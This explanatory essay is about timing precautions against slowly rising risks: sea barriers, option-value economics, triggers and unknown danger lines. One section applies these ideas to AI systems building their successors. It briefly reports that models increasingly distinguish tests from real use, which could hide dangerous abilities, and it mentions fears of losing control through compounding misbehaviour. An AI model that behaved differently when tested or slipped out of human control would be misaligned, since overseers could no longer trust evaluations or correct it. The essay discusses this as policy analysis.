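# When to act on a slowly rising risk: option value, triggers and thresholds for AI self-improvement

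## What makes a slowly rising risk hard to time

A slowly rising risk is a danger whose probability or size grows over time and which has not yet caused its main harm. Examples include the sea rising towards a coastal town, a bank that loses money quarter after quarter, and an epidemic in its first weeks. Most such dangers can be met with precautions, meaning costly measures that prevent or reduce the harm if they are in place in time, but it is hard to decide when to begin them. Acting at once may mean paying for protection that nobody turns out to need, while waiting until the danger is plain may leave too little time to build the protection before the danger arrives. Economists, flood engineers, psychologists, bank supervisors and historians of technology have worked on this choice, mostly separately, and people who make and regulate AI have recently begun to work on it too.

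### A town on a rising sea

One example is a town behind a sea wall. The sea is rising, and nobody knows how fast it will keep rising. The council can build a storm-surge barrier across the estuary, but the barrier would take decades to plan and build, and the town could not sell it back afterwards. When should the council order it?

Suppose the wall can protect the town from storms until the sea has risen half a metre, and beyond that a bad storm floods the streets. The half-metre mark is the town's danger line, meaning the level of a rising quantity beyond which serious harm follows. This council knows where its line is, but in many other cases nobody does. Even on a coast, the line is partly a matter of choice. *Responding to change*, a planning guide from Otago Regional Council in New Zealand, puts it at the point where the community, the council or the local Māori authorities can no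 longer meet the aims they set themselves.

Planners can know how much sea-level rise a coastal defence can withstand without knowing when the sea will reach that level. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, estimates that a defence built for half a metre of rise lasts 90 years if the world keeps emissions low, 60 years if emissions are very high, and 30 years in a high-end case that includes processes scientists understand poorly.

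The council can work out how late it can decide by subtracting the lead time from those dates. The lead time is the time between deciding on a precaution and having it in place, and thirty years is realistic for works on this scale. Utrecht University's *Adapting to climate change will take time, so we need to hurry* gives about thirty years for the design and construction of the Delta Works, the Dutch system of dams and barriers, and sixteen for the Eastern Scheldt barrier alone. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, says in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* that the successor to London's present Thames barrier must work by 2070, and it plans to choose that successor by 2040.

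| How the sea rises | Margin lasts | Latest safe order | Order today | Order in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | 90 years | in 60 years | ready 60 years early | ready 30 years early |
| Very high emissions | 60 years | in 30 years | ready 30 years early | ready just in time |
| High-end case | 30 years | today | ready just in time | ready 30 years late |

No column is right in every scenario. The scenarios also stay close together for the first few decades, so the council cannot tell which one it is in by looking at the harbour.

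### Too early and too late

Acting too early costs money. The Environment Agency expects to spend about £16.2 billion on the Thames estuary between 2023 and 2100, on land, upkeep and wildlife habitat as well as a new barrier. Its *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the increase since 2012 at around 50%. A barrier may also cause ecological damage because it alters the flow of salt water and sediment, according to Climate-ADAPT, a European information site on adapting to climate change. Most of this is irreversible. If the sea turns out to rise slowly, the council will have built a barrier with money it could have spent on schools for sixty years.

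Ordering early also means choosing a design with less information. In 2012 the Thames planners favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier at Woolwich or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 their review had found the costs and benefits of all the options much closer together. The 2012 ranking no longer held, and the agency kept every option open.

The effect on public trust is harder to estimate. *Cities and Settlements by the Sea* (Glavovic, Dawson and colleagues, 2022), a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment, reports that people who distrust the authorities are less willing to pay for flood insurance or to support moving homes away from the shore. A barrier that stands idle for decades might plausibly cause such distrust, but this is a guess. After one flood warning that proves wrong, residents may be less willing to listen to the council's next one.

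The standard example of acting too late is the Dutch flood of 1953. In the 1930s the hydraulic engineer Johan van Veen found that many dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands were too low to withstand a severe storm. His superiors at the public works ministry ignored his reports, and he began writing in an engineering journal as "Dr. Cassandra", according to the Watersnoodmuseum's *The history of the Delta Works*. The government set up a commission that included Van Veen in 1939, but Germany invaded a year later and the money was gone. Post-war reconstruction then took precedence, according to Canon van Nederland's *The great flood*, and Van Veen submitted his Delta Plan only towards the end of January 1953. The flood came within days, and closing the burst dikes took until the end of the year.

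The Dutch built the Delta Works after the flood, so the plan was still useful, though too late for that flood. Harm, like cost, can be irreversible to different degrees. A town can rebuild its houses but cannot bring back the drowned, and some dangers would leave nobody alive to build a barrier afterwards. A cost that the town cannot recover is a reason to be surer before spending, while a harm that it cannot undo is a reason to spend before being sure.

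With a given gauge and a given barrier, the council can reduce one error only by increasing the other. If, with 1953 in mind, it resolves never to be late, it must order the barrier at the first hint of a fast rise. Some of those hints will be false alarms, because tide-gauge readings vary from year to year with the weather and with slow cycles in the ocean. If the council resolves never to waste money, it must wait for proof, which takes years of readings and leaves less time to build. A better gauge, a barrier that goes up faster, or one that costs less to undo would ease both problems.

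Acting early can even make a later disaster worse. Glavovic and colleagues note that flood defences last for decades and attract new building behind them, so more people are exposed if the defences eventually fail. Households that trust a levee may also see less need to protect themselves. A town can therefore build its first wall too early and then, because its residents feel safe, build its second too late.

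### Three families of rule

A council that wants to decide in advance when to act needs an indicator, a measured quantity that tracks the risk. The obvious one for the town is the water level at the harbour's tide gauge. A trigger is a reading of the indicator, fixed in advance, at which a stated action is due. In *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, a study of a Dutch sea dam, the indicator is the average rate of sea-level rise over ten years and the trigger is 10 millimetres a year. A tripwire is a trigger defined by an event or a new ability that shows the danger line is near. For the town, it might be the first windless day on which an ordinary high tide wets the quay.

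Van Veen's measurements of the dikes were in effect an indicator, but the Netherlands had no rule that tied them to an action.

One rule is to act now. The council orders the barrier on the evidence it has, and perhaps builds it for a metre of rise instead of half a metre. The reasons for doing so are that a barrier takes a long time to build and that some harm is permanent. Glavovic and colleagues similarly argue that coastal adaptation will be more successful if it starts in good time and allows for the long-term rise to which the world is already committed. The council doesn't need a gauge or a second vote, but it knowingly accepts the risk of building too early. In the slowest of the three scenarios, the barrier would sit idle for sixty years.

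The opposite advice is for the council to keep measuring and build only when learning more no longer justifies the delay. Waiting preserves option value, economists' term for what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. *Optimal dynamic climate adaptation pathways* (2024), a study of New York City, found that decision makers may do better to defer a barrier and dike system, depending on the current sea level and the competing projects. It also found that softer measures alone gave adequate protection in only a few of its scenarios, so deferring the barrier seldom removes the need for it. While it waits, the council can raise and flood-proof houses, which is quicker and cheaper than building hard defences and gives it more time. The rule is hard to follow in practice because, although the calculation gives a point at which waiting should stop, the council can always commission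 another study.

A preset trigger is a middle course between these. The council commits today to build when the gauge reaches a stated reading. That reading has to be well below the danger line, because the sea keeps rising during construction. At 5 millimetres a year, it rises 15 centimetres in the thirty years it takes to build the barrier, so the trigger must be at least 15 centimetres below the line. If the rate then doubles, the sea rises that far in fifteen years, and the barrier is finished fifteen years too late.

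London's plan is a loose version of this rule. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* divides the work into phases whose dates may move after each monitoring review. The 2023 review moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the choice of a new barrier from 2050 to 2040. It also lengthened the planning time for defences downstream from five years to between ten and fifteen. All these changes call for an earlier start, and a plan left unreviewed since 2012 would have missed them. Officials still use their judgment at each review, which a strict trigger would not allow. AI companies have also adopted triggers, called capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards.

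A trigger depends on a reliable indicator and on the will to act when it fires. The council can still make the early error if the trigger fires when the danger is absent (a false alarm), and the late error if it explains away a real warning.

### Machines that build their successors

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026) retells this argument in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and regards the whole notion as speculative. AI developers describe something more gradual. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that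 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, while people still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic also wrote that a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help did not yet exist and was not inevitable. By September, leading labs were calling that prospect near, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

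AI self-improvement shares most of the town's problem. The risk rises gradually as people hand one task after another to machines. The harm, if it comes, may be permanent. Anthropic fears that the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Nobody knows when that would happen, or whether progress will level off first, which would be the equivalent of the slow sea. The precaution under discussion is a slowdown or a pause, which would sacrifice whatever good the delayed systems would have done. Unlike the town, careful developers also have competitors, and careless ones will catch up if they carry on while the careful ones slow down.

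The lead time depends on the kind of pause. Anthropic observes that a single company can stop at once, but to much less effect. A pause that binds several companies in several countries needs a way for each to check that the others have stopped, and the comparable systems for arms treaties took decades to build. Such a pause also has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

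Tests of AI systems may become less reliable as the risk grows, unlike the town's tide gauge, which works as well in a high sea as in a low one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. A Georgetown University report, described in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), warned that self-improving systems can speed up progress while making risks harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to change before its harms are known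 and hardest to change afterwards.

### Where evidence about timing can come from

We can't replay the town's century to compare different times of acting, so the evidence on timing is indirect. Theory can show whether a longer lead time or a more permanent harm should make us act earlier or later, if its assumptions hold, but it can't supply the numbers for a real coast or laboratory. Experiments that give volunteers small versions of the choice reveal habits that a theory of ideal choosers leaves out, but the stakes are modest and the choices play out over an hour or two. Case histories involve real stakes and let us trace who knew what and when, as with Van Veen. But they are a biased sample, because a disaster like the 1953 flood, which has a museum, is more likely to be commemorated than a barrier that turned out to be unnecessary.

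Operating records are the closest thing we have to a test of preset triggers. Where supervisors or flood agencies have worked under written rules for years, we can check how often a trigger fired, how often it was a false alarm, and whether anyone then did what the rule required. But those rules mostly cover dangers that had struck before, often many times, and we have no similar series of past cases for AI systems that build their successors.

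## Theory: what it is worth to wait

The usual test for a public project is whether its expected benefits exceed its costs. A project that passes may still be a mistake to build today, because the test compares building with never building and ignores the option of deciding next year. Two 1974 papers on the destruction of nature put a value on that option. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs will, in certain important cases, weaken the case for the activity that causes them. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain value with its average will choose the irreversible course too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

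The reasoning is easiest to follow in a later restatement by one of these three economists, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. An owner can develop a tract of land now, or leave it wild and decide again in a second period, by which time the value of each use will be plain. Development is permanent. An owner who waits will pick whichever use turns out better, and so can expect the average of the best outcomes. An owner who ignores the coming news, and settles today on the use with the higher average, can expect only the best of the averages. The average of the best is never smaller than the best of the averages, and the difference between them is the quasi-option value. (The "quasi" separates it from an older "option value" in environmental economics, which depends on people's dislike of risk.)

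### A precaution that costs 100

The same option-value calculation applies to the forest and to a town behind a sea wall, but waiting is the cautious course only in the forest, where the irreversible act is felling the trees. For the town, the irreversible act is spending money on the wall, and waiting leaves people exposed to flooding.

Suppose a precaution costs the council 100, which it can never recover. With probability 0.4 the danger is real and will later do 300 of harm, all of which the precaution would prevent. The expected harm from never acting is at least 0.4 × 300 = 120, which is more than 100, so the precaution passes the usual test. But suppose also that within a year the council will learn for certain whether the danger is real, and that the precaution will work just as well then. If the danger is real, waiting the year adds harm D, perhaps from storms that winter.

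Acting now costs 100. Waiting costs 0.4 × (100 + D) on average, because the council pays for the precaution and suffers D only if the danger is real. Waiting is cheaper if D is below 150. With D at 50, waiting costs 60 and saves the council 40. With D at 200, waiting costs 120, so the council should act at once.

The same calculation gives the probability at which to stop waiting. With D at 50, the council would buy under the usual test as soon as the danger was more than about 29% likely. If it can wait and learn, it should buy at once only when the probability is above 67%.

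A year is rarely enough to find out whether a danger is real. Suppose instead that the council learns the truth with probability q, and otherwise buys anyway, since 100 is still less than 120. Waiting now costs 0.4D + 100 − 60q, and the limit on D falls to 150q. If there is one chance in five of an answer, the council should wait only while D is below 30. If there is no chance of an answer, any positive D rules out waiting, even though the council is as uncertain as it was at the start, with the odds still at four in ten. Uncertainty therefore justifies waiting only if the council might learn more in the meantime.

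Fisher makes the same point about the general model, and *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, also states that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) turned this point into a rule that firms should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information from waiting.

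The news must also be able to change the decision. After the year is up, the precaution is worth buying if the danger is more than one-third likely. If a study could move the estimate only from 0.4 to 0.35 or 0.45, the council would buy the precaution either way, so the study is no reason to delay, however good the science. When officials advise waiting for more evidence, the council can ask them which finding would lead it to drop the precaution, and how likely that finding is within the year.

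The limit on D also depends on how much of the cost the council could recover. If the council could resell the precaution for 70 after learning that there was no danger, acting now would cost 100 − 0.6 × 70 = 58 on average, and waiting would cost less only if D were below 45. In *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, Abel, Dixit, Eberly and Pindyck found the same pattern for firms. The option to sell capacity later generally raises the incentive to invest now, while the option to expand later lowers it.

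### Two things called option value

Economists who study business investment reached the idea in a different way. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay at that price. At 10% interest, building now yields a net $300, so a firm that had to build now or never should build now. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86.

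Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought this approach to a wide audience. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), following earlier work by Mensink and Requate, shows that their option value is not quite equivalent to the older quasi-option value, although Fisher had argued that it was. Quasi-option value is what the news is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. In the council's case, where the truth is certain to arrive, it is 60, whatever D is. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is what the council gains from being free to wait, after subtracting the expected loss from delay. It is 60 − 0.4D, and it falls to zero once D reaches 150.

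Mixing them up leads to bad advice. If a council is told only that "the information is worth 60", the harm done while waiting must still be subtracted before that figure can support delay. Traeger's rule for using quasi-option value correctly is to act now only if the gain from acting now rather than never exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to buy later even without news. For the council, the gain is 20 + 0.4D and the other two values are 60 and 20, which again puts the limit at a D of 150.

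### The threshold for a risk that keeps moving

The council received its news only once, but a tide gauge keeps producing readings, and after each one the council can buy or wait again. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved a continuous version of this problem. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park. Building it would damage the park permanently, while a decision to wait could be reversed at any time, so the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, which the paper works out.

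Let V be the present value of the harm a precaution would avert if it were in place today, and let C be the precaution's cost. V follows geometric Brownian motion, which means that it drifts and fluctuates by percentages from year to year. The best policy is to wait until V first reaches a fixed threshold and then adopt the precaution. A higher threshold makes the net benefit, V − C, larger but delays it.

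Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, build the whole rule on this trade-off. If V stands at V₀ today and the council sets the bar at V*, then one unit of money payable on the day V reaches the bar is worth (V₀/V*)^b today. The number b measures how fast delay eats into the benefit: raising the bar by 1% cuts that present worth by about b%. The council should choose V* to make (V* − C) × (V₀/V*)^b as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives V* = b(V* − C), which rearranges to

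V* = C × b/(b − 1).

The number b depends on three quantities. The interest rate is r. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V. The payout rate, δ, is what a year of waiting forgoes as a share of V, which for a precaution means the harm it would have averted that year. V then grows at r − δ a year on average, and b is the solution greater than one of

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

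This equation gives the power of V whose average growth rate equals the interest rate. The option's value must grow at this rate because an unused option yields nothing while the council holds it, so its only return is its rise in value. The σ² term appears because V raised to a power above one curves upwards, so upward swings in V add more than equal downward swings take away.

Pindyck uses an interest rate and a payout rate of 4%. With these values, the middle term vanishes and b(b − 1) = 0.08/σ². At 20% volatility, which is McDonald and Siegel's yearly figure for the stock market, b is 2 and the council should wait until V is twice the cost. At 40% volatility, b is about 1.37 and the council should wait until V is about 3.7 times the cost. The journal version of their paper, McDonald and Siegel (1986), reports the same multiple of two for reasonable parameter values when investors dislike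 risk but hold diversified portfolios.

| Volatility of V | Payout rate 2% | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

*The multiple of its cost that a precaution must be worth before the council buys it, at 4% interest.*

The left-hand column applies to a slowly rising risk. Such a danger does little harm this year, so a year's delay forgoes little and the payout rate is low. The formula therefore gives the longest waits for dangers whose harm lies mostly in the future. Part of the wait has nothing to do with learning. At a payout rate of 2%, the multiple would be 2 even with no volatility, because V would grow steadily and the council would save interest by paying later. Waiting is sound advice only if a precaution bought late still works, and it won't if the danger has an unknown threshold beyond which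 the harm is permanent.

More volatility means more waiting in this model because the decision-maker sees V exactly at every moment, so every movement in V is news. This is consistent with the two-period example. The volatility in the formula should measure how far the council's estimate is likely to move in a year, which can be small even when the estimate is very uncertain. If nobody knows whether a danger will do 10 or 1,000 of harm, and nobody will know next year either, the estimate will hardly move and there is little reason to wait for news.

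There is little evidence on how much option value changes real public decisions. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. It also describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues (2008) of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents valued waiting a year to learn more at over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. The survey sample was small and the answers were hypothetical, and I would not apply either study's result to a sea barrier.

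### Where the assumptions give way

V moves smoothly in the basic model, so the council can always see it approaching the threshold. McDonald and Siegel also solved a case in which V can drop to zero without warning. For a precaution, this happens when the flood comes and there is nothing left to avert. The solution is the same, except that the yearly chance of the drop is added to the discount rate. With 4% interest, 20% volatility and no expected growth in V, a 10% yearly chance of a drop lowers the multiple from 2 to about 1.5. The risk of sudden harm is therefore a reason to act earlier, though the council still waits to some extent.

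The multiple follows from the assumption that V moves in percentage steps. Dixit and colleagues show that if V moves in steps of fixed size, the council should wait until V exceeds the cost by a fixed sum, whatever the cost is. If V tends to return to a normal level, the margin depends on where V stands. In one of their numerical cases, the margin over cost is only about 13% when the bar is twice the normal level, compared with 86% when V has no normal level to return to. The council would therefore need to know how V moves before applying any of these rules, and a few decades of readings may not be enough to tell.

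It would also need to know the odds. Firms can sometimes infer volatility and the right discount rate from the prices of traded assets that move with their project. Where no such asset exists, Pindyck points out, theory does not supply a correct discount rate. No market trades the harm that a storm barrier would avert. In the table, at a payout rate of 4%, the threshold for acting is 1.4 times the cost if volatility is 10% and 3.7 times if it is 40%, so a council unsure which volatility applies cannot say which threshold to use. The direction of an effect can also depend on what is held constant. Pindyck finds that a higher interest rate lengthens the wait because he keeps the payout rate constant, while McDonald and Siegel find that it shortens the wait because they keep the growth of V constant.

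The cost may be as uncertain as the benefit. Lapeyre and Quinet (2017) derived a threshold for public investments that allows for several uncertain quantities at once, and their simulations led them to recommend paying more attention to the risks in construction costs. The OECD paper raises a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody has reliable probabilities for climate catastrophes. It adds that waiting may still help if it reveals those probabilities. That is fair, but the case for delay then depends, again, on a forecast of what we will learn.

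Finally, the theory assumes a single decision-maker who pays for the precaution, suffers the harm and carries out the plan. If any of these assumptions fails, the answer in the two-period example can change. When D is 200, acting now is right, but if half of that loss falls on a neighbouring town, a council that counts only its own 100 will wait. When D is 50, waiting is right, but next year's council may lack the money or the nerve to act on bad news, and the town would then suffer the full 300. If the chance that it follows through is below one-half, the present council does better to buy now. Pindyck notes that a firm may have to invest quickly to forestall a competitor, which makes the option to wait worth little. With a precaution, competition can instead favour delay, because the others learn for free from whoever pays first.

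### Buying a precaution in stages

So far the example has assumed that the council buys the whole precaution or none of it, but most large precautions can be bought in stages. The early stages, such as design, land purchase and permits, often cost much less than construction, yet they can take a decade or more, as they did on the Thames.

In the earlier case where D is 200, acting now costs 100 and waiting costs 120 on average. The council could instead split the precaution into a first stage that costs 20 and a second that costs 80. The first stage would avert nothing by itself, but it would let the council finish much faster if the danger is real, which cuts the loss from the year's delay from 200 to 50. The council would pay 20 today and, only if the danger is real, 80 for the second stage and 50 in losses. The average cost is 20 + 0.4 × 130 = 72, which is lower than the cost of taking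 the full precaution now or waiting.

Starting early also costs less than the 20 spent on the first stage. If the danger is real, the council would have had to spend that money anyway. The money is wasted only if there is no danger, which has a probability of 0.6, so the expected cost of starting early is 0.6 × 20 = 12. Splitting the work may raise the total bill, but in this example the second stage could cost 150 instead of 80 before staging lost its advantage over buying everything today.

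An early stage can also provide information. Suppose D is 50 but passive waiting has only a 20% chance of revealing the truth. Waiting costs 108 on average, so the council should buy the whole precaution now for 100. If a monitoring programme that costs 10 would raise that chance to 90%, monitoring for a year before deciding costs 76 on average, including the programme. The council should be willing to pay up to 34 for the programme.

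Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's 1974 result assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. Often, though, information arrives only because somebody has started. A town learns how a barrier affects its estuary, and what its contractors actually charge, by building a small one. In such cases the value of learning is a reason to start on a small scale, and a council that only waits bears the losses from delay without gaining that information.

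Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, similarly treat construction as a series of payments, each of which buys the right to make the next. A builder who gets bad news halfway can stop and save the remaining payments. The first stage should therefore have to meet a lower threshold than the whole project, because the council can lose only what it has spent so far.

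Not every precaution can be divided into stages this way. Half a storm barrier keeps out no water, and once the piers are built, a council may find it politically impossible to stop, so its first payment commits it to all the rest. Each stage has to end at a point where stopping is a real choice. The United States government had such a point between making a swine flu vaccine and giving it to the whole population, but in 1976 it decided to do both in one step.

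## Theory: permanent harm, hidden danger lines and learning

In the council's examples so far, only the spending was irreversible. The precaution still worked when the council bought it a year late, and the delay cost a known sum. But delay can also remove the chance to prevent the harm. Suppose again that the precaution costs 100, the danger is real with probability 0.4, and the council will learn within a year whether it is real. This time, if the danger is real, it strikes during that year with probability p. If it strikes, the council suffers the full harm, H, which no later spending can undo, and no longer has a reason to buy the precaution.

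Waiting saves the council 100 if there is no danger, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average. It costs an extra H − 100 if the danger is real and strikes early, or 0.4 × p × (H − 100) on average. If H is 300, the council should act at once only if p is above 75%, but if H is 3,000, a p of just over 5% is enough.

| Permanent harm, H | None of the cost recoverable | 70 of the 100 recoverable |
|---|---|---|
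| 300 | 75% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 1.6% |

*The chance that a real danger strikes within the year, above which the council should act at once.*

### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) distinguishes the sunk costs of a precaution from its sunk benefits. Money spent on a precaution today can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but the precaution also prevents permanent damage, which is a reason to act now. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both reasons, so it can favor acting too early or too late.

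The 60 gained by waiting comes entirely from the case in which the danger proves unreal and the council would regret having paid, while the loss from waiting comes entirely from the case in which the danger is real. Pindyck calls these the good-news principle and the bad-news principle. Two people who agree on the odds can therefore disagree about when to act, because one is thinking of a wasted barrier and the other of a flooded town. They can resolve this only by comparing how large the two regrets would be.

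Permanence matters only if someone may later want to reverse the decision. Pindyck's example is carbon emissions, which in practice cannot fall below zero. The permanence of today's emissions should affect policy if people may later want to remove carbon from the air faster than they can. Even without that possibility, early cuts can be worthwhile because deep cuts cost disproportionately more than shallow ones. A cut now may avoid the need for one twice as deep later, which would cost more than twice as much.

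An earlier paper, *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998), put both irreversibilities into one model. A pollutant builds up and slowly decays, and the yearly harm from each ton fluctuates unpredictably, like V in the investment-threshold formula. At any time the government can end all emissions permanently, at a sunk cost of $2 billion. With interest at 4%, decay at 2% a year and volatility at 20%, it should do so once the yearly harm reaches $32 a ton. Without uncertainty the trigger would be $16. If the harm is now $20, ending emissions passes the usual cost-benefit test, but the government should still wait.

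Making the pollution permanent changes less than one might expect. If the pollutant never decayed, the same formula would put the trigger at about $21 instead of $32. But it would also lower the trigger without uncertainty, to about $11, so uncertainty still doubles the bar. Pindyck's explanation is that acting commits the government to the cost of every future reduction, while waiting another month adds only that month's emissions. The result depends on harm that arrives in small instalments. It gives no guidance for a danger that could do most of its damage during the month in question. (*A remark on R.S. Pindyck* later showed that the model's solution is wrong where the harm rises with the square of the pollution, but confirmed the simpler linear case from which these figures come.)

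### What the early climate models found

Climate policy was the first large test of these ideas. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed the case for emitting less today, to avoid permanent environmental damage, against the case for investing less in pollution control, to avoid paying for equipment that turns out to be useless. Pindyck reports that in Kolstad's two-period model, the net effect depends on how quickly greenhouse gases decay, how quickly the equipment wears out, and how much good the government expects emission cuts to do.

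Kolstad then added learning to an established model of the climate and the economy, with twenty ten-year periods. Only the sunk investment in equipment for cutting emissions affected the result, because temperature responded to emissions so slowly that society could always correct an error by cutting a little more later. The prospect of learning therefore called for weaker cuts in the near term. His *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* also suggests that a temporary carbon tax may do better than a permanent one, because it leaves more flexibility.

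Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, added uncertainty and learning to an existing empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, governments should cut emissions less today if better information is coming. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, likewise notes that the irreversibility of policy costs often outweighs that of environmental damage. Many economists had assumed that the prospect of better information called for larger cuts today. Arrow and Fisher, and Henry, had shown that it can justify protecting a forest, and advisers applied that conclusion to greenhouse gases. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails the standard mathematical conditions for doing so.

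In these results, "less" means less than a government would cut if it had to decide once, with no prospect of scientists learning more. That could still be far more than governments were doing. The models also left out catastrophes. Clarke and Reed (1994), whose work Pindyck summarises, studied a sudden collapse that reduces welfare to zero for ever. If the yearly chance of collapse is the same however much people pollute, they should pollute more than they would without the risk, because polluting less would not make them safer and they can expect a shorter future. If the chance rises steeply with the stock of pollution, they should pollute less. Between these cases, the risk can justify either more or less pollution. A possible catastrophe is therefore a reason for an early precaution only to the extent that the precaution makes it less likely.

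### Prudence and risk aversion

The council in the examples cares only about averages. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked how the case for early action depends on people's attitude to risk. They wanted to know whether economics supports the precautionary principle. As stated in the Rio Declaration of 1992, the principle is that scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

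Gollier and colleagues model two societies that consume a substance which may be toxic. Both face the same odds of the same harm, which grows with the total consumed over two periods. Between the periods, the first society will receive research on the toxicity, while the second will learn nothing. They treat the first as the case of greater scientific uncertainty, because its beliefs could change more, and ask whether it should consume less than the second at the start.

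A society that expects the report can adjust its later consumption to the danger, so it expects to be better off. That is a reason to consume more now. But its future is also more variable, because it will take large risks after good news and small ones after bad. People who save when their future is uncertain will therefore consume less now.

Economists call the second tendency prudence. It measures how strongly uncertainty about future income makes someone save, whereas risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes a gamble. If v is the utility of consumption, absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. The report calls for earlier restraint only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion (P > 2A).

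For example, if people feel the same about gambling a given percentage of their consumption whether they are rich or poor, a single number g, their relative risk aversion, describes their attitude to risk. At consumption c, A is g/c and P is (g + 1)/c, so the condition becomes g < 1. A person with g = 1 is indifferent between keeping their current consumption and tossing a coin to double or halve it, and the condition holds for people who would prefer to take that bet.

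In one simulation, Gollier and colleagues set g at 0.5 and made the report steadily more informative, from useless to good enough to move even odds to 70:30. First-period consumption fell from 10 to 4, and to below 2 when they also made it impossible to remove the toxin faster than it decays. With g at 1, the report made no difference until that constraint began to bind. With g at 2 and no such constraint, a better report raised first-period consumption.

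Surprisingly, more risk-averse people are less cautious here. They are also more prudent, but risk aversion counts double in the condition, so the reassurance of being able to adjust later outweighs their wish to save.

The condition is demanding. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of g from 0.1 to 100, and note that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have returned so much more than bonds. Prudence above twice risk aversion is enough for the people in the example, whatever the risk, because their utility functions belong to a particular family. Outside that family, Gollier and colleagues show that even when prudence exceeds that level, one can always construct a case in which better information leads to less restraint, unless the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) found that irreversibility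 favours caution in a wider range of problems than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to keep more options open under uncertainty has a weak economic basis. A council that wants to act early therefore needs an estimate of how large and how lasting the harm would be, because disagreement among scientists is not enough to justify acting.

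### A danger line at an unknown place

In most of these models, harm grows smoothly. But many slowly rising risks have a danger line, and often nobody knows where it is. Suppose a quantity rises in steps of 1, and the line is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. The first step has a 10% chance of crossing it. After six safe steps, the line must lie between 6 and 10, so the next step has a 25% chance of crossing it.

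With other starting beliefs, six safe steps would be evidence that stepping is safe. Suppose every step carries the same independent risk, either 20% or 2%, and both are equally likely at first. The first step then has an 11% chance of disaster. After six safe steps, the 2% figure has become much more plausible, and the chance of disaster on the next step is about 6%. The record is the same as in the earlier example, but here a safe step is evidence about the ground in general, not only about the part already covered.

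The risk of the next step can still rise after a run of safe steps even if there may be no line at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no line exists, and that otherwise it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, as before. Six safe steps cut the probability that a line exists from 50% to 29%, but they raise the risk of the next step from 5% to 7%, because any line must now lie within the remaining four steps.

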